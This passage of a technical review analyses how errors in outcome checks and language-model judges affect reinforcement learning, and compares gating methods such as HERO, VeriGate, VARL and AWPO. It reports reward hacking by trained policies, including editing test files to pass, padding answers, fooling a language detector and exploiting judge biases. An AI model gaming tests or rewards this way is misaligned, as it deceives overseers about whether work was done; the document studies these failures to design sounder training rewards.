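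The initial error rate is a worse guide to how much training suffers. Egashira and colleagues compared a check that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer with one that accepted them on both sides. The one-sided check made fewer errors at the start, but training with it ended worse, particularly for OLMo, probably because the policy learned to over- or underestimate consistently.

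Even extreme false negatives did less damage. One check rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected almost everything. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to fool the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic. A policy can adapt to this error because a correct response can still earn the reward, but it cannot adapt if a check rejects every response in a domain.

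Gupta and Joshi list similar failures with real judges. Stock openings easily swayed one judge, and 94% of the policy's outputs became a single opening phrase. With another judge, 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed, mostly to empty answers. The policies in these cases trained on the judge's verdict alone.

### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Whether random false positives or random false negatives do more harm depends on the pass rate. At a pass rate of 12.8%, Rad and colleagues' formula predicts that training is more than twice as fast with the check that has 70% false negatives as with the one that has 70% false positives. At a pass rate of 87.2%, the two speeds swap. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Mitsuhashi and colleagues in which random false negatives did more damage on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.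 This doesn't necessarily contradict Rad and colleagues, since many current models solve most of those problems.

For systematic errors, Arunkumar and colleagues found that over-acceptance did more harm relative to how badly the reward ranked responses. Their models explain why an access-control rule allowed or blocked a request. A program can list exactly which of the request's ten features determined the decision, so both the decision and the reasons given for it can be rewarded exactly. The true score for the reasons combines the share of cited features that are relevant with the share of relevant features that are cited.

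They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on the exact reward or on a degraded version of it, starting from a true score of 0.731. Where there were two runs, the table gives their average:

| Training reward | Tends to score | Final true score | Loss compared with the exact reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | – | 0.871 | – |
| Language-model judge | too low | 0.865 | 0.006 |
| Calculated from an outdated rule set | too low | 0.858 | 0.013 |
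| Can't distinguish related features | too high | 0.825 | 0.046 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | too low | 0.821 | 0.050 |
| Misreads 15% | too low | 0.663 | 0.208 |
| Misreads 30% | too low | 0.641 | 0.230 |
| Checks only the decision | too high | 0.714 | 0.157 |
| No penalty for irrelevant features | too high | 0.692 | 0.179 |
| Checks only whether the cited features suffice | too high | 0.653 | 0.218 |

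With the last two rewards, the model learned to pad its answers, because citing nearly every feature satisfied both rewards even when only three features mattered. With the decision-only reward, every rollout soon had the right decision, so 137 of the 150 steps provided no signal.

Arunkumar and colleagues summarize the results with a formula:

loss ≈ β · s · u

Here s is the selection error, the probability that the worse of two responses gets the higher reward, and u is the share of training steps in which the rewards within a group differ. The factor β was 1.81 for rewards that score too high and 0.77 for those that score too low, a ratio of 2.3. The proposed explanation is that the policy can learn to produce worthless responses when they are scored too high, while scoring too low mostly wastes good responses.

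Over-acceptance did not necessarily cause the largest losses. Misreading 30% of features at random caused a slightly larger loss than the worst padding reward. The ratio measures loss per unit of wrong ranking that reaches the update, and the random errors reached it at every step. The comparison also mixes the sign of the errors with whether they were systematic or random. The rewards that scored too high all had systematic errors, while four of the seven runs with rewards that scored too low had random ones. A better test of whether the sign matters would use a reward that systematically scores too low and that the policy can learn to exploit.

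In a second implementation, the effect had the same sign but was smaller. The reward for sufficient features caused a drop of between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten runs, compared with 0.218 before, and Arunkumar and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. The ratio was 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5.

The judge did no measurable harm, although it scored the starting policy's responses well above their true scores. It ranked responses more accurately, with a selection error of 0.09, and GRPO depends mainly on the ranking. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single run in which the judge only had to identify which features a response cited.

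### Judge error changes with the policy

A judge's error rate measured before training covers only the initial policy's responses. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked what happens as training changes the policy. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions. The judge decided which criteria on a list each response met, and its verdicts were the only reward. GPT-4o-mini was the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B the strong one. A panel of three frontier models, not used in training, served as the reference.

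Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what share of the criteria the judge had just begun to accept, weighted by importance, were rejected by the whole panel. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% for medicine and between 19% and 28% for science, with no upward trend.

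Before training, the weak judge wrongly accepted a criterion in only 10.3% of its medical verdicts. The judge didn't change during training, so the growing share of wrong credit must come from changes in the responses.

Part of the rise may not be exploitation. Once the policy meets the criteria it can really meet, the hard ones remain, and new credit for them is more likely to be wrong. But this should also affect the strong judge, and its share didn't rise. Results on HealthBench, an outside benchmark, also suggest a real loss of quality. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

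The kinds of mistakes hardly changed during training. The weak judge accepted responses that met only part of a criterion, implied a required statement without making it, or just touched on the right topic. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many. A developer could therefore look for these weaknesses before training, even though it is hard to predict how often they will eventually cause mistakes.

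Policies exploit some judge weaknesses much sooner than others. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers built eight biases into a judge. Policies began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

A better judge doesn't correct a bad list of criteria. Gupta and Joshi found that even after training with the strong judge, models that compared responses without the list chose the untrained policy's response on 78.4% of prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the trained policy's responses had become more complete but less accurate and less concise.

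### Is noise tolerable or destructive?

Studies reach opposite conclusions about noise partly because they examine different errors. Gupta and Joshi compare two examples. In the first, researchers reversed the rewards for a random 40% of questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. In the second, researchers replaced correct answer keys with the model's own wrong answers. Replacing 10% of the keys lowered the average score over five benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. Random reversals have no common direction and largely cancel out. The model already tends to give its own wrong answers, so rewarding them strengthens that tendency.

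A systematic error can also be harmless if it is hard to exploit. Weak test suites for MBPP raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out tests by only 0.2. The false positives did not become more common over 800 steps.

The training setup explains some of the remaining disagreement. The experiments in *Noise-corrected GRPO* used a fixed number of passes over the data, a KL penalty and no clipping of probability ratios. Random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that even random errors lower final accuracy under a KL penalty. In a short test, restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points.

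Some results don't fit the theory. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers reversed the rewards for 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems, since it could complete more than half of them when given the first 60% of each. An improvement in that model is therefore weak evidence that a judge's errors did no harm.

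In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 training studies use a Qwen model. Most of the tasks are mathematical, few of the trained models have more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results come from one run or one combination of policy and judge. The survey compares the direction of effects across studies, not their size. I would therefore trust the distinction between random and exploitable errors, but I would not treat any particular error rate as a safe limit.

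### From one faulty reward to a sum

Published practice offers little direct evidence about adding outcome and judge rewards together. RLVR, a term that Gupta and Joshi trace to the Tülu 3 training recipe, replaces the learned reward model rather than adding to it, and DeepSeek used the two kinds of reward on different prompts. Instruction following is an exception, because a response can meet a checkable constraint, such as a word count, and still ignore the request. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes earlier work that supplements the check with a preference reward model or a language model that judges whether the response does what the user wanted. It objects to these additions because they require more memory and computation.

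*Right in the Right Way* (2026) compares adding the two rewards with multiplying them, using a discriminator trained with human demonstrations as the judge. The choice made little difference in a bug-fixing task, but it mattered a lot in a coding task based on the number puzzle Countdown, because the policy could easily cheat the outcome check. The discriminator could easily detect the cheating, but when the rewards were added, a cheating program could still earn a positive reward for passing the check. So adding the rewards can preserve the outcome check's errors as well as the judge's.

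For random judge errors, the earlier formula extends easily to a sum. Suppose the outcome check is always right and a pass/fail judge makes random errors. Apart from a constant, the expected summed reward is then

(1 + λJ) · r*

Before division by the standard deviation, the expected update keeps its direction as long as λJ is above −1. At λ = 1, a judge with J = −0.1, like the check that ruined Rad and colleagues' policy, would only shrink the expected reward difference between right and wrong responses from 1 to 0.9. In groups where every response fails, however, the judge's random errors still produce a full-size update that is pure noise.

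Exploitable errors are harder for the outcome check to correct. Suppose 2% of responses are correct, 15% are wrong but contain a trigger that the judge accepts, and the rest are plainly wrong. At λ = 1, these responses receive rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the average reward is 0.19. In the simple model from Shang and colleagues, the logit of the correct responses grows at 0.02 × 1.81 = 0.036 and that of the trigger responses at 0.15 × 0.81 = 0.12. The trigger responses' logit grows more than three times as fast, even though correct responses receive twice the reward. Once trigger responses dominate, the average reward approaches 1 and their advantage approaches 0, while a correct response still receives about 1 more than average. The policy can then recover, unless correct responses have become too rare to appear in its groups.

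Egashira and colleagues came close to testing this by alternating between the faulty check and the true one. When they used the true check in one step out of ten, training that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed. This didn't prevent collapse with the harmful trigger, but using the true check in every second step did. In most cases the trigger remained even when training succeeded, because the policy learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty check then rewarded every response equally, so only the true check still affected the update.

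## What changes when the judge counts only where the outcome check allows it?

When the outcome and judge rewards are simply added, a wrong response can get a positive advantage from its judge score alone, and on hard prompts even a small λ is enough. Several methods prevent this with a gate, a rule that determines for each rollout or group whether the judge's score counts. The gates described here base that decision on the outcome check. Most prevent a failure from outranking a pass in the same group, but they differ in how they handle groups with no passes.

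### Judge credit only for passing responses

The simplest gate multiplies the two rewards. With R = r(1 + s), a failure gets 0 whatever its judge score, and a pass gets between 1 and 2. In the running example the mean reward is 0.4:

| Rollout | r(1 + s) | Centred reward | Advantage | Advantage in the plain sum, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 1.9 | +1.5 | +2.12 | +2.05 |
| 2 (right) | 1.3 | +0.9 | +1.27 | +1.07 |
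| 3 (wrong) | 0 | −0.4 | −0.56 | +0.41 |
| 4 (wrong) | 0 | −0.4 | −0.56 | −0.57 |
| 5–8 (wrong) | 0 | −0.4 | −0.56 | −0.74 |

Rollout 3 now gets the same negative advantage as the other failures. A failure can't get a positive advantage in any group, because its reward of 0 is the lowest possible and so can't be above the mean.

The gate protects correct responses less well. Suppose seven of eight rollouts pass, and the judge gives six of them 0.9 and the seventh 0.3. The mean reward is 1.59, so the seventh response, with a reward of 1.3, becomes less likely even though it is correct. If all eight pass, the judge alone determines the update, and ordinary GRPO still applies it at full size.

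*Right in the Right Way* uses a slightly different product, R = r · s, in its method, VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning). The judge is a discriminator, a model that estimates the probability that a response came from the demonstrations rather than the policy. It keeps training alongside the policy, so the way it scores responses changes.

Using r · s instead of r(1 + s) makes a passing response's advantage depend much more on the judge's score. In the running example, r · s gives rollout 1 an advantage of +2.5 and rollout 2 only +0.5. If rollout 2's judge score fell below about 0.13, its advantage would be negative, even though it passed the check and six of the eight responses are wrong. That is bad if the check is right and the judge is wrong. But if rollout 2 had passed by cheating, a low judge score would stop r · s from reinforcing it, while r(1 + s) would still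 reinforce it strongly.

The expected value of r · s is the pass rate times the average judge score among passes. A policy that passes half the time with an average score of 0.9 has an expected reward of 0.45, while one that passes 80% of the time with an average score of 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.40. Training can therefore favor the policy that solves fewer problems, even though a pass always gets a higher reward than a failure within a group. With r(1 + s), the same policies have expected rewards of 0.95 and 1.20.

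The bug-fixing experiment used faulty competition programs with human-written fixes. VARL raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept its edits about as small as the human ones. Training on the outcome reward alone reached similar accuracy, but the policy learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. The sum, r + s, worked about as well as VARL here, probably because small edits look human and don't stop a program from passing the tests, so the two rewards rarely conflicted.

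They did conflict on the Countdown puzzles, where the policy returns the test file along with its solution and can pass by editing the test. Outcome-only training led to cheating in over 96% of responses, with or without a KL penalty. With VARL the rate was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, close to what training on the untampered tests achieved.

A short calculation shows why the sum did worse here. A tenth of the demonstrations also cheated. If 96% of the policy's passing programs cheat, an ideal discriminator trained on equal numbers of these programs and demonstrations scores a cheating program 0.10/(0.10 + 0.96) = 0.09 and an honest one 0.90/(0.90 + 0.04) = 0.96. With the sum, a cheating program gets a reward of 1.09 and an honest attempt that fails gets about 0.96, so a policy that can't yet solve the puzzle gets more reward by cheating. With the product, the rewards are 0.09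 and 0.

Cheating still earns a higher product than an honest failure, and in a group without an honest success, ordinary GRPO would scale that small difference up to a full-sized advantage. VARL therefore needs a policy that sometimes solves the puzzle honestly, as this one did at the start. It also benefits from a judge that adapts. Cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell back, probably because the judge had learned to recognize it, so the result doesn't show that the gate would work with a fixed judge.

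### A small bonus instead of a product

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* tests a more cautious version. The outcome reward r is the share of constraints that a response meets, such as a word limit, and the judge can add a fixed bonus:

R = r + 0.1 if r > 0 and s > τ, otherwise R = r

The threshold τ is the judge's average score on the training data. Prompts have at most five constraints, so meeting one more adds at least 0.2, which the bonus can't outweigh. But the gate opens once a response meets one constraint, so a response that breaks four out of five can still get the bonus.

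A judge bonus might be needed because training on outcomes alone can lower response quality. Averaged over five model configurations, outcome-only training raised the share of prompts with all constraints met from 27.0% to 44.9% but lowered response quality from 4.51 to 2.96 on a 1-to-10 scale. With the bonus from a 30-billion-parameter judge, the two models tested ended with quality scores of 5.43 and 5.32 and met the constraints on 26.9% and 41.0% of prompts, respectively.

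Those quality scores are biased in the judge's favor, because the evaluation used the same grading instructions as the training, though with a different model. Three outside benchmarks, with nine measures in total, are a fairer test. Across the two models, training with the stronger judge's bonus beat outcome-only training in 14 of 18 comparisons. When each model's own starting version served as the judge, the count was 10 of 18, close to the 9 expected by chance. Because the baseline had no judge at all, these comparisons don't show how much the gate contributed.

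A gate of this kind keeps a faulty score from rewarding failed responses, but the policy can still exploit the score with responses that pass. In a related experiment, the bonus was again at most 0.1 and only for responses with r > 0, but it was larger the more predictable the response was under the starting model. The policy learned to repeat itself. The average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, below the 2.16 of outcome-only training.

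Passing responses can also get a lower reward just because they are unusual. In *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*, Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026) give a pass a reward of 1 plus a bonus that is never negative, while a failure gets 0 or less. The bonus comes from comparing the response's gradient with that of an expert solution, not from a judge. On six problems with several valid methods, correct responses that used the expert's method had an average similarity of 0.45, compared with 0.13 for correct responses that used another method. If every response in a group passed, the update would make the unusual solutions less likely even though they are correct.

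### Separate bands for passes and failures

Multiplication discards the judge's opinion of failures. Tao and colleagues keep it but limit what it can do. Their method, HERO (hybrid ensemble reward optimization), rescales the judge's scores into two narrow bands that don't overlap. Among the failures in a group, let u be the judge's score rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and do the same separately among the passes. The reward is then

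R = −α + 2αu for a failure, and R = 1 − β + 2βu for a pass

For problems with easily checked answers, α and β are 0.05, so failures get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 and passes get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. In the running example, rollout 3 scores highest among the failures and gets 0.05. Its advantage is −0.39, compared with −0.58 under the outcome reward alone and −0.62 for rollouts 5 to 8. The update still discourages rollout 3, but a little less because of the judge's mistake.

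HERO then multiplies all of a group's rewards by a weight, between 0.5 and 2 by default, that is larger when the judge's scores vary more. The weight is the same for the whole group, so it cancels when ordinary GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Tao and colleagues nevertheless report that it raised accuracy on HardVerify-Math, the 250 problems with awkward answer formats, from 69.4% to 73.2%. Either their training code doesn't divide by the standard deviation, or a difference of this size, about ten problems, can arise by chance.

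They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 2,000 problems, with AceMath-7B-RM as the judge, and also tried ungated weighted sums:

| Training reward | Average of four easy-to-check benchmarks | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 58.3% | 61.0% |
| Judge only | 56.4% | 57.2% |
| Sum, 10% weight on the outcome | 57.6% | 60.2% |
| Sum, 50% weight on the outcome | 58.7% | 61.4% |
| Sum, 90% weight on the outcome | 55.9% | 60.4% |
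| HERO | 62.0% | 73.2% |

This is one of the few direct comparisons of a gate with a plain sum, and the gate clearly won. The sums ended up close to outcome-only training, which doesn't fit well with Tao and colleagues' warning that naive blending destabilizes training. Oddly, the sum that gave the judge the least weight did worst on the easy benchmarks. One possible reason is that AceMath's scores don't stay between 0 and 1, and their average rose above 40 during judge-only training. If the scores were added unscaled, the judge could dominate the sum even at a weight of 10%, and the comparison would be weak evidence about a properly scaled sum.

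HERO's gain over the best sum on HardVerify-Math is about 30 problems, with one attempt per problem and GPT-4o as the grader, which is probably too large to be chance. On a second, weaker model, HERO beat outcome-only training by a smaller margin on the easy benchmarks, 40.1% to 37.6%, and scored lower on HardVerify-Math, 28.4% to 31.6%. Replacing the reward model with one ten times larger made little difference. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points on the easy benchmarks and fell by 1.8 on HardVerify-Math.

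### The judge as a fallback

Agrawal and colleagues give the judge the narrowest role. VeriGate uses its judge, a process reward model, only when every rollout in a group fails. A mixed group gets the ordinary outcome-only advantages, and an all-pass group gets no update.

VeriGate doesn't turn the step scores into a single score for the response. Each step instead gets the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps in the same response:

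cⱼ = sⱼ + sⱼ₊₁ + … + s_S

Here sⱼ is the judge's score for step j, and S is the number of steps. VeriGate subtracts the mean of all such sums in the group, divides by their standard deviation, and applies the result to every token in the step. A step's credit therefore depends partly on what follows it, and a good opening can become more likely even if the response ends badly.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to all of the judge's sums for a prompt, or multiplying them all by the same factor, leaves the advantages unchanged. So the policy can't gain from a trick that raises every score equally. But it might gain from length if the step scores lie between 0 and 1. Suppose one response has three steps that each score 0.9, and another has eight steps that each score 0.5. The sums are 2.7, 1.8 and 0.9 for the short response, and run from 4.0 down to 0.5 for the long one.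 The mean over all eleven steps is 2.13. Only one step of the short response is above that mean, but the first four steps of the long one are, so the update favors the long response despite its lower step scores.

These are the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on MATH:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only, GRPO | 71.11% | 39.80% | 15.10% | 24.8% |
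| Outcome only, Dr. GRPO | 71.80% | 44.40% | 15.66% | 26.6% |
| Judge only, product of step scores | 31.16% | 14.20% | 3.61% | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, with the gate | 71.00% | 39.60% | 25.30% | 26.7% |
| VeriGate without the gate (judge only) | 67.7% | 34.00% | 7.23% | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 72.10% | 41.60% | 27.71% | 27.8% |

Using the process reward model as the outcome reward lowered final GSM8K accuracy to 31.16%, compared with 71.11% for outcome-only training. Adding the gate while keeping the same judge and product score recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, so the gate accounts for most of the improvement. VeriGate's step-by-step advantages added about one more point on average.

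The 7-billion-parameter model did not collapse when trained on the judge alone. It scored 92.00% on GSM8K, compared with 92.33% for outcome-only training. One reason may be that training updated only a small set of added weights, which limits how much a policy can change. VeriGate beat outcome-only GRPO by an average of 1.6 points with this model and 3.0 points with the smaller one.

Agrawal and colleagues report a gain of about 20% for the smaller model. This figure is an average of relative improvements, and most of it comes from AMC, where the scores are consistent with a lead of about ten problems on a test of 83. Dr. GRPO, which uses no judge and only drops some of GRPO's normalization, achieved more than half of that gain and did better on MATH-500.

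The ungated runs in the table leave out the outcome reward, so they don't test a sum of outcome and judge rewards. The closest test is another experiment, in which the researchers added the outcome reward to every step's score on all prompts. Giving the outcome more weight brought no consistent improvement and sometimes lowered accuracy, mainly on GSM8K and AMC.

### A weight that depends on the spread

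Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AWPO*, replace the on/off gate with a sliding weight. They train models to call software tools. The outcome reward checks the format and measures how closely the call matches the correct one, and a language model scores the reasoning from 0 to 1. The method computes two sets of advantages, one from the outcome reward and one from the plain sum of both rewards. The weight of the second set depends on the standard deviations within the group:

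w = σ_sum / (σ_outcome + σ_sum)

The idea is to rely on the judge more when the outcome reward barely distinguishes between rollouts. In the running example, σ_outcome is 0.433 and σ_sum is 0.610, so w is 0.58, even though the outcome check is right about every rollout.

Suppose the two sets of advantages get weights of 1 − w and w. Each weight then contains the same standard deviation that its advantages were divided by, and these cancel. What remains is

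(2 × centred r + centred s) / (σ_outcome + σ_sum)

Within a group, that is a plain sum with λ = 0.5, and rollout 3 gets exactly zero. The weight therefore halves the judge's influence in mixed groups but doesn't eliminate it, and on a harder prompt the wrong response would still gain.

Two cut-offs can set w to zero. One applies when the group's average outcome reward has reached its maximum, so the judge has no effect on groups where every response passes. The other applies when w exceeds a limit, to reduce the influence of a noisy judge. This second cut-off works against the method's purpose, because σ_outcome is 0 and w is almost exactly 1 when all outcome rewards in a group are equal. Any limit noticeably below 1 therefore removes the judge's signal from the groups that have no other signal.

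Lin and colleagues justify the approach with a bound on how much one update can improve the objective:

expected improvement ≤ c₁ρ²V + c₂V/B

V is the variance of the advantages, ρ measures how well they align with directions in which the policy can change, and B is the batch size. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on things like the learning rate. Adding a judge can raise V, and therefore the bound, when the outcome rewards have become nearly identical.

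But this is an upper bound on the improvement, so raising it doesn't guarantee a better result. The second term comes from gradient noise, and it has a plus sign here but would have a minus sign in a guarantee of minimum improvement. A judge that returned random numbers would raise V without changing ρ²V, so it would raise the bound while making training worse. The bound also applies to the reward used in training, which may differ from the intended one.

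The experiments are more persuasive. Adding the judge's score to the outcome reward without a gate improved only marginally on outcome-only GRPO and sometimes did worse than DAPO, another outcome-only method. A 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on multi-turn tool use was about 41.6% with the baseline RL method and 52.1% with the full method. The full method also gives more weight to prompts of medium difficulty and limits the size of updates more tightly, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of w.

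### What should happen when every response fails?

These are the effects of each method under ordinary GRPO, with the AWPO row assuming weights of 1 − w and w:

| Method | Advantage of rollout 3 | All-fail group | All-pass group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, λ = 1 | +0.41 | Judge sets the update | Judge sets the update |
| r(1 + s) | −0.56 | No update | Judge sets the update |
| HERO, α = β = 0.05 | −0.39 | Judge sets the update | Judge sets the update |
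| VeriGate | −0.58 | Judge sets the update, step by step | No update |
| AWPO | 0 | Judge sets the update, unless the limit on w excludes the group | No update |

The methods that close the leak in mixed groups differ in how they treat all-fail groups, where every response fails the outcome check. Multiplicative gates keep the judge's scores out of these groups, while HERO and VeriGate use the judge to score them. On a hard problem set, all-fail groups can be most of the groups.

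The argument for leaving groups with no passing response alone is that a judge tends to be least reliable on hard problems, as the process reward model was on DAPO-MATH, and that these groups have no pass to outrank a bad response with a high score. Tao and colleagues tried judge-only training on problems where generated solutions had failed the check, using AceMath as the judge. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to nearly zero at step 150, while the judge's scores kept climbing. Shang and colleagues showed that even an accurate judge of partial progress can leave a policy stuck on a mediocre response.

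The case for using the judge is that the model may learn nothing without it. On the same kind of hard-to-check problems, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 47.4% on the easy benchmarks after outcome-only training, slightly below the 48.2% it started with. It reached 56.8% with HERO and 55.1% with judge-only training, so most of the gain seems to have come from the judge. The judge-only score presumably comes from a different run or from before the collapse. HERO didn't show the same collapse, perhaps because the groups with at least one pass kept correcting the policy. Egashira and colleagues saw something similar when they used a correct check in only some of the training steps.

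An ablation also suggests that ranking failures helps more than ranking passes. The HERO model reached 65.2% on HardVerify-Math with judge scores for passes only, and 68.4% with judge scores for failures only. But HERO ranks failures in groups that also contain passes, as well as in groups where every response fails, so the ablation doesn't show which kind of group produced the benefit.

Comparing VeriGate with outcome-only GRPO best isolates the judge's effect, because the two methods differ only in groups where every response fails the outcome check. Using the judge in those groups raised scores by an average of 3.0 points for the small model and 1.6 for the larger one. Agrawal and colleagues also trained the small model only on the 2,969 MATH prompts that it still always failed after a round of GRPO. It then scored 68.0% on GSM8K with VeriGate and 49.4% with outcome-only training. Both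 scores are below the 71.1% from outcome-only training on the full set, so part of VeriGate's lead here comes from a smaller loss of accuracy.

The same experiment casts doubt on the usual explanation, that partial credit leads the policy to full solutions. The pass rate on the hard prompts stayed close to zero, at 1.6% with VeriGate and 1.7% with the product of step scores as the reward. A second process reward model rated VeriGate's reasoning higher, at 0.14 compared with 0.03, so the responses may have improved in ways that don't show in the final answer. But these results give developers little reason to expect that adding a judge will help a model solve the hardest problems.

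The judge can also have limited influence, rather than full influence or none. If the training code doesn't divide by the standard deviation, HERO's narrow bands limit the judge in all-fail groups too, just as a small λ does in a sum. With the running example's judge scores and eight failures, the two highest-scoring responses would get advantages of +0.07 instead of +1.71. In that case, the small size of these updates might explain HERO's stability.

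### Correct answers that the check rejects

All of these gates rely on the outcome check being right when it marks a response as failed. Suppose rollout 3 is actually correct but fails the check because it gives its answer in an unusual format. The judge's score of 0.9 was then accurate, and the plain sum with λ = 1 would have reinforced the response. With r(1 + s), its advantage is −0.56, the same as for a nonsense response. VeriGate gives it −0.58, because it doesn't use the judge's scores when the group is mixed. HERO ranks it above the other failures but far below every pass, and with an advantage of −0.39, the update still makes this correct response less likely.

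This is a serious drawback where checks are strict. On HardVerify-Math-style answers, even the best rule-based checker that Tao and colleagues tested rejected 31.6% of correct responses. They present HERO as a way to give such responses more credit, but with α = 0.05 it adds at most 0.05 on a scale where a pass earns about 1.

If the check rejects every response in a group, for example because the required format is unusual or the answer key is wrong, HERO and VeriGate can still reinforce a correct response that the judge recognizes, whereas a multiplicative gate gives no update. This is another reason to let the judge rank failures. But if the key is wrong and one response happens to match it, that response passes, and all three methods rank it above every correct response in the group.

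## When does a gate on disagreement help?

The gates described so far use only the outcome check. A disagreement gate compares the check's verdict with the judge's score and acts on the rollouts where they differ. For each of these rollouts, it can use the outcome reward alone, drop the rollout from the update, or get a new score from a better judge.

In the running example, the two rewards differ by more than 0.5 on rollout 2, a pass that the judge scored 0.3, and on rollout 3, a failure that it scored 0.9. The table shows the advantages at λ = 1 under ordinary GRPO, assuming that the outcome check is right about all eight rollouts and that the better judge scores rollout 2 at 0.9 and rollout 3 at 0.2.

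| Rollout | Plain sum | Ignore the judge on 2 and 3 | Drop 2 and 3 | Ask a better judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | +2.05 | +2.09 | +2.58 | +1.73 |
| 2 (right) | +1.07 | +1.29 | 0 | +1.73 |
| 3 (wrong) | +0.41 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.60 |
| 4 (wrong) | −0.57 | −0.48 | −0.37 | −0.46 |
| 5–8 (wrong) | −0.74 | −0.64 | −0.55 | −0.60 |

All three actions stop the update from reinforcing rollout 3. Dropping also discards rollout 2, one of the two correct responses, so only rollout 1 is reinforced. The better judge produces almost the same advantages as the outcome reward alone, so calling it adds almost nothing here. It can help only where the outcome check is sometimes wrong.

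A gate that ignores a judge score must put a neutral value in its place, and the table uses the group's mean judge score of 0.4. Code that sets the score to 0 instead gives the rollout the lowest score in the group. Rollout 2's advantage would then be +0.84, lower than with the judge's own score.

### The condition for ignoring the judge

Leave out the division by the standard deviation for now. The update is the outcome gradient plus λ times the judge's gradient, and the judge's gradient splits into a part from the rollouts where the two rewards agree and a part from those where they disagree:

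g = g_r + λ · g_agree + λ · g_disagree

Let g* be the gradient of the intended reward. A small step of size η along any update u changes the average intended reward by about η times the inner product of g* and u. The gate removes only the last term, and everything else cancels when we compare the two updates. Ignoring the judge on disagreements therefore helps exactly when

g* · g_disagree < 0

In words, the gate helps only if the judge's contribution on those rollouts points against the intended gradient. Neither λ nor the judge's quality on other rollouts affects the sign.

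Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, prove a version of this for agents that play video games and receive a bonus for actions common in their own best episodes. Their idealized update multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its score. The inner product then becomes an average of the extra score times the true advantage. If we treat a whole response as one action and write A* for its intended reward minus the policy's average, the quantity to check is

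D = average of (s − s̄) · A* over all rollouts, counting agreeing rollouts as 0

In the running example with r* = r, rollout 2 contributes −0.1 × 0.75 = −0.075 to the sum and rollout 3 contributes 0.5 × (−0.25) = −0.125. Both are negative, so ignoring the judge helps. Now suppose that rollout 3 is actually correct and the check rejected it because of its notation. Three of the eight responses are then correct, and the contributions become −0.06 and +0.31. Ignoring the judge now hurts, although the outcome rewards, the judge scores and the gaps between them haven't changed.

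### Which signal errs, and how often the policy succeeds

When a pass/fail judge accepts a response that the outcome reward marks as a failure, it makes the policy more likely to produce that response. This helps if such responses are correct more often than the policy's average response. When the judge rejects a response that the outcome reward marks as a pass, it makes that response less likely, which helps if such responses are correct less often than average.

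This differs from asking whether the judge is probably right. In the earlier Bayes calculation, 51% of the rejected responses that the lenient judge accepted were correct, compared with 80% of all responses. The judge is right about these responses slightly more often than not, but they are still worse than average, so making them more likely lowers accuracy.

Let p be the share of all responses that are correct. For each kind of disagreement, let a be the share of correct responses that end up there, and b the share of wrong responses that do. Then

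D = (judge's verdict − its acceptance rate) · p(1 − p) · (a − b)

The table applies this to the two judges from the Bayes calculation, with the same outcome check and assumption of independent errors. It leaves out the common factor p(1 − p), which doesn't affect the sign.

| Share of responses that are correct | Lenient judge accepts a failure | Lenient judge rejects a pass | Strict judge accepts a failure | Strict judge rejects a pass |
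|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.16 | −0.05 | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| 30% | −0.13 | −0.07 | +0.03 | −0.07 |
| 80% | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.02 | −0.17 |

With the lenient judge, ignoring every disagreement helps at any pass rate. With the strict judge, the two kinds of disagreement have opposite effects, and their net effect changes sign when about 15% of responses are correct. Ignoring all disagreements does harm below that rate, because it discards the judge's reliable acceptances of correct answers that were wrongly marked as failures, and helps above it, because the judge rejects so many correct answers. A one-sided gate, which ignores the strict judge's rejections of passes but keeps its acceptances of failures, works better at every pass rate than ignoring all disagreements or none.

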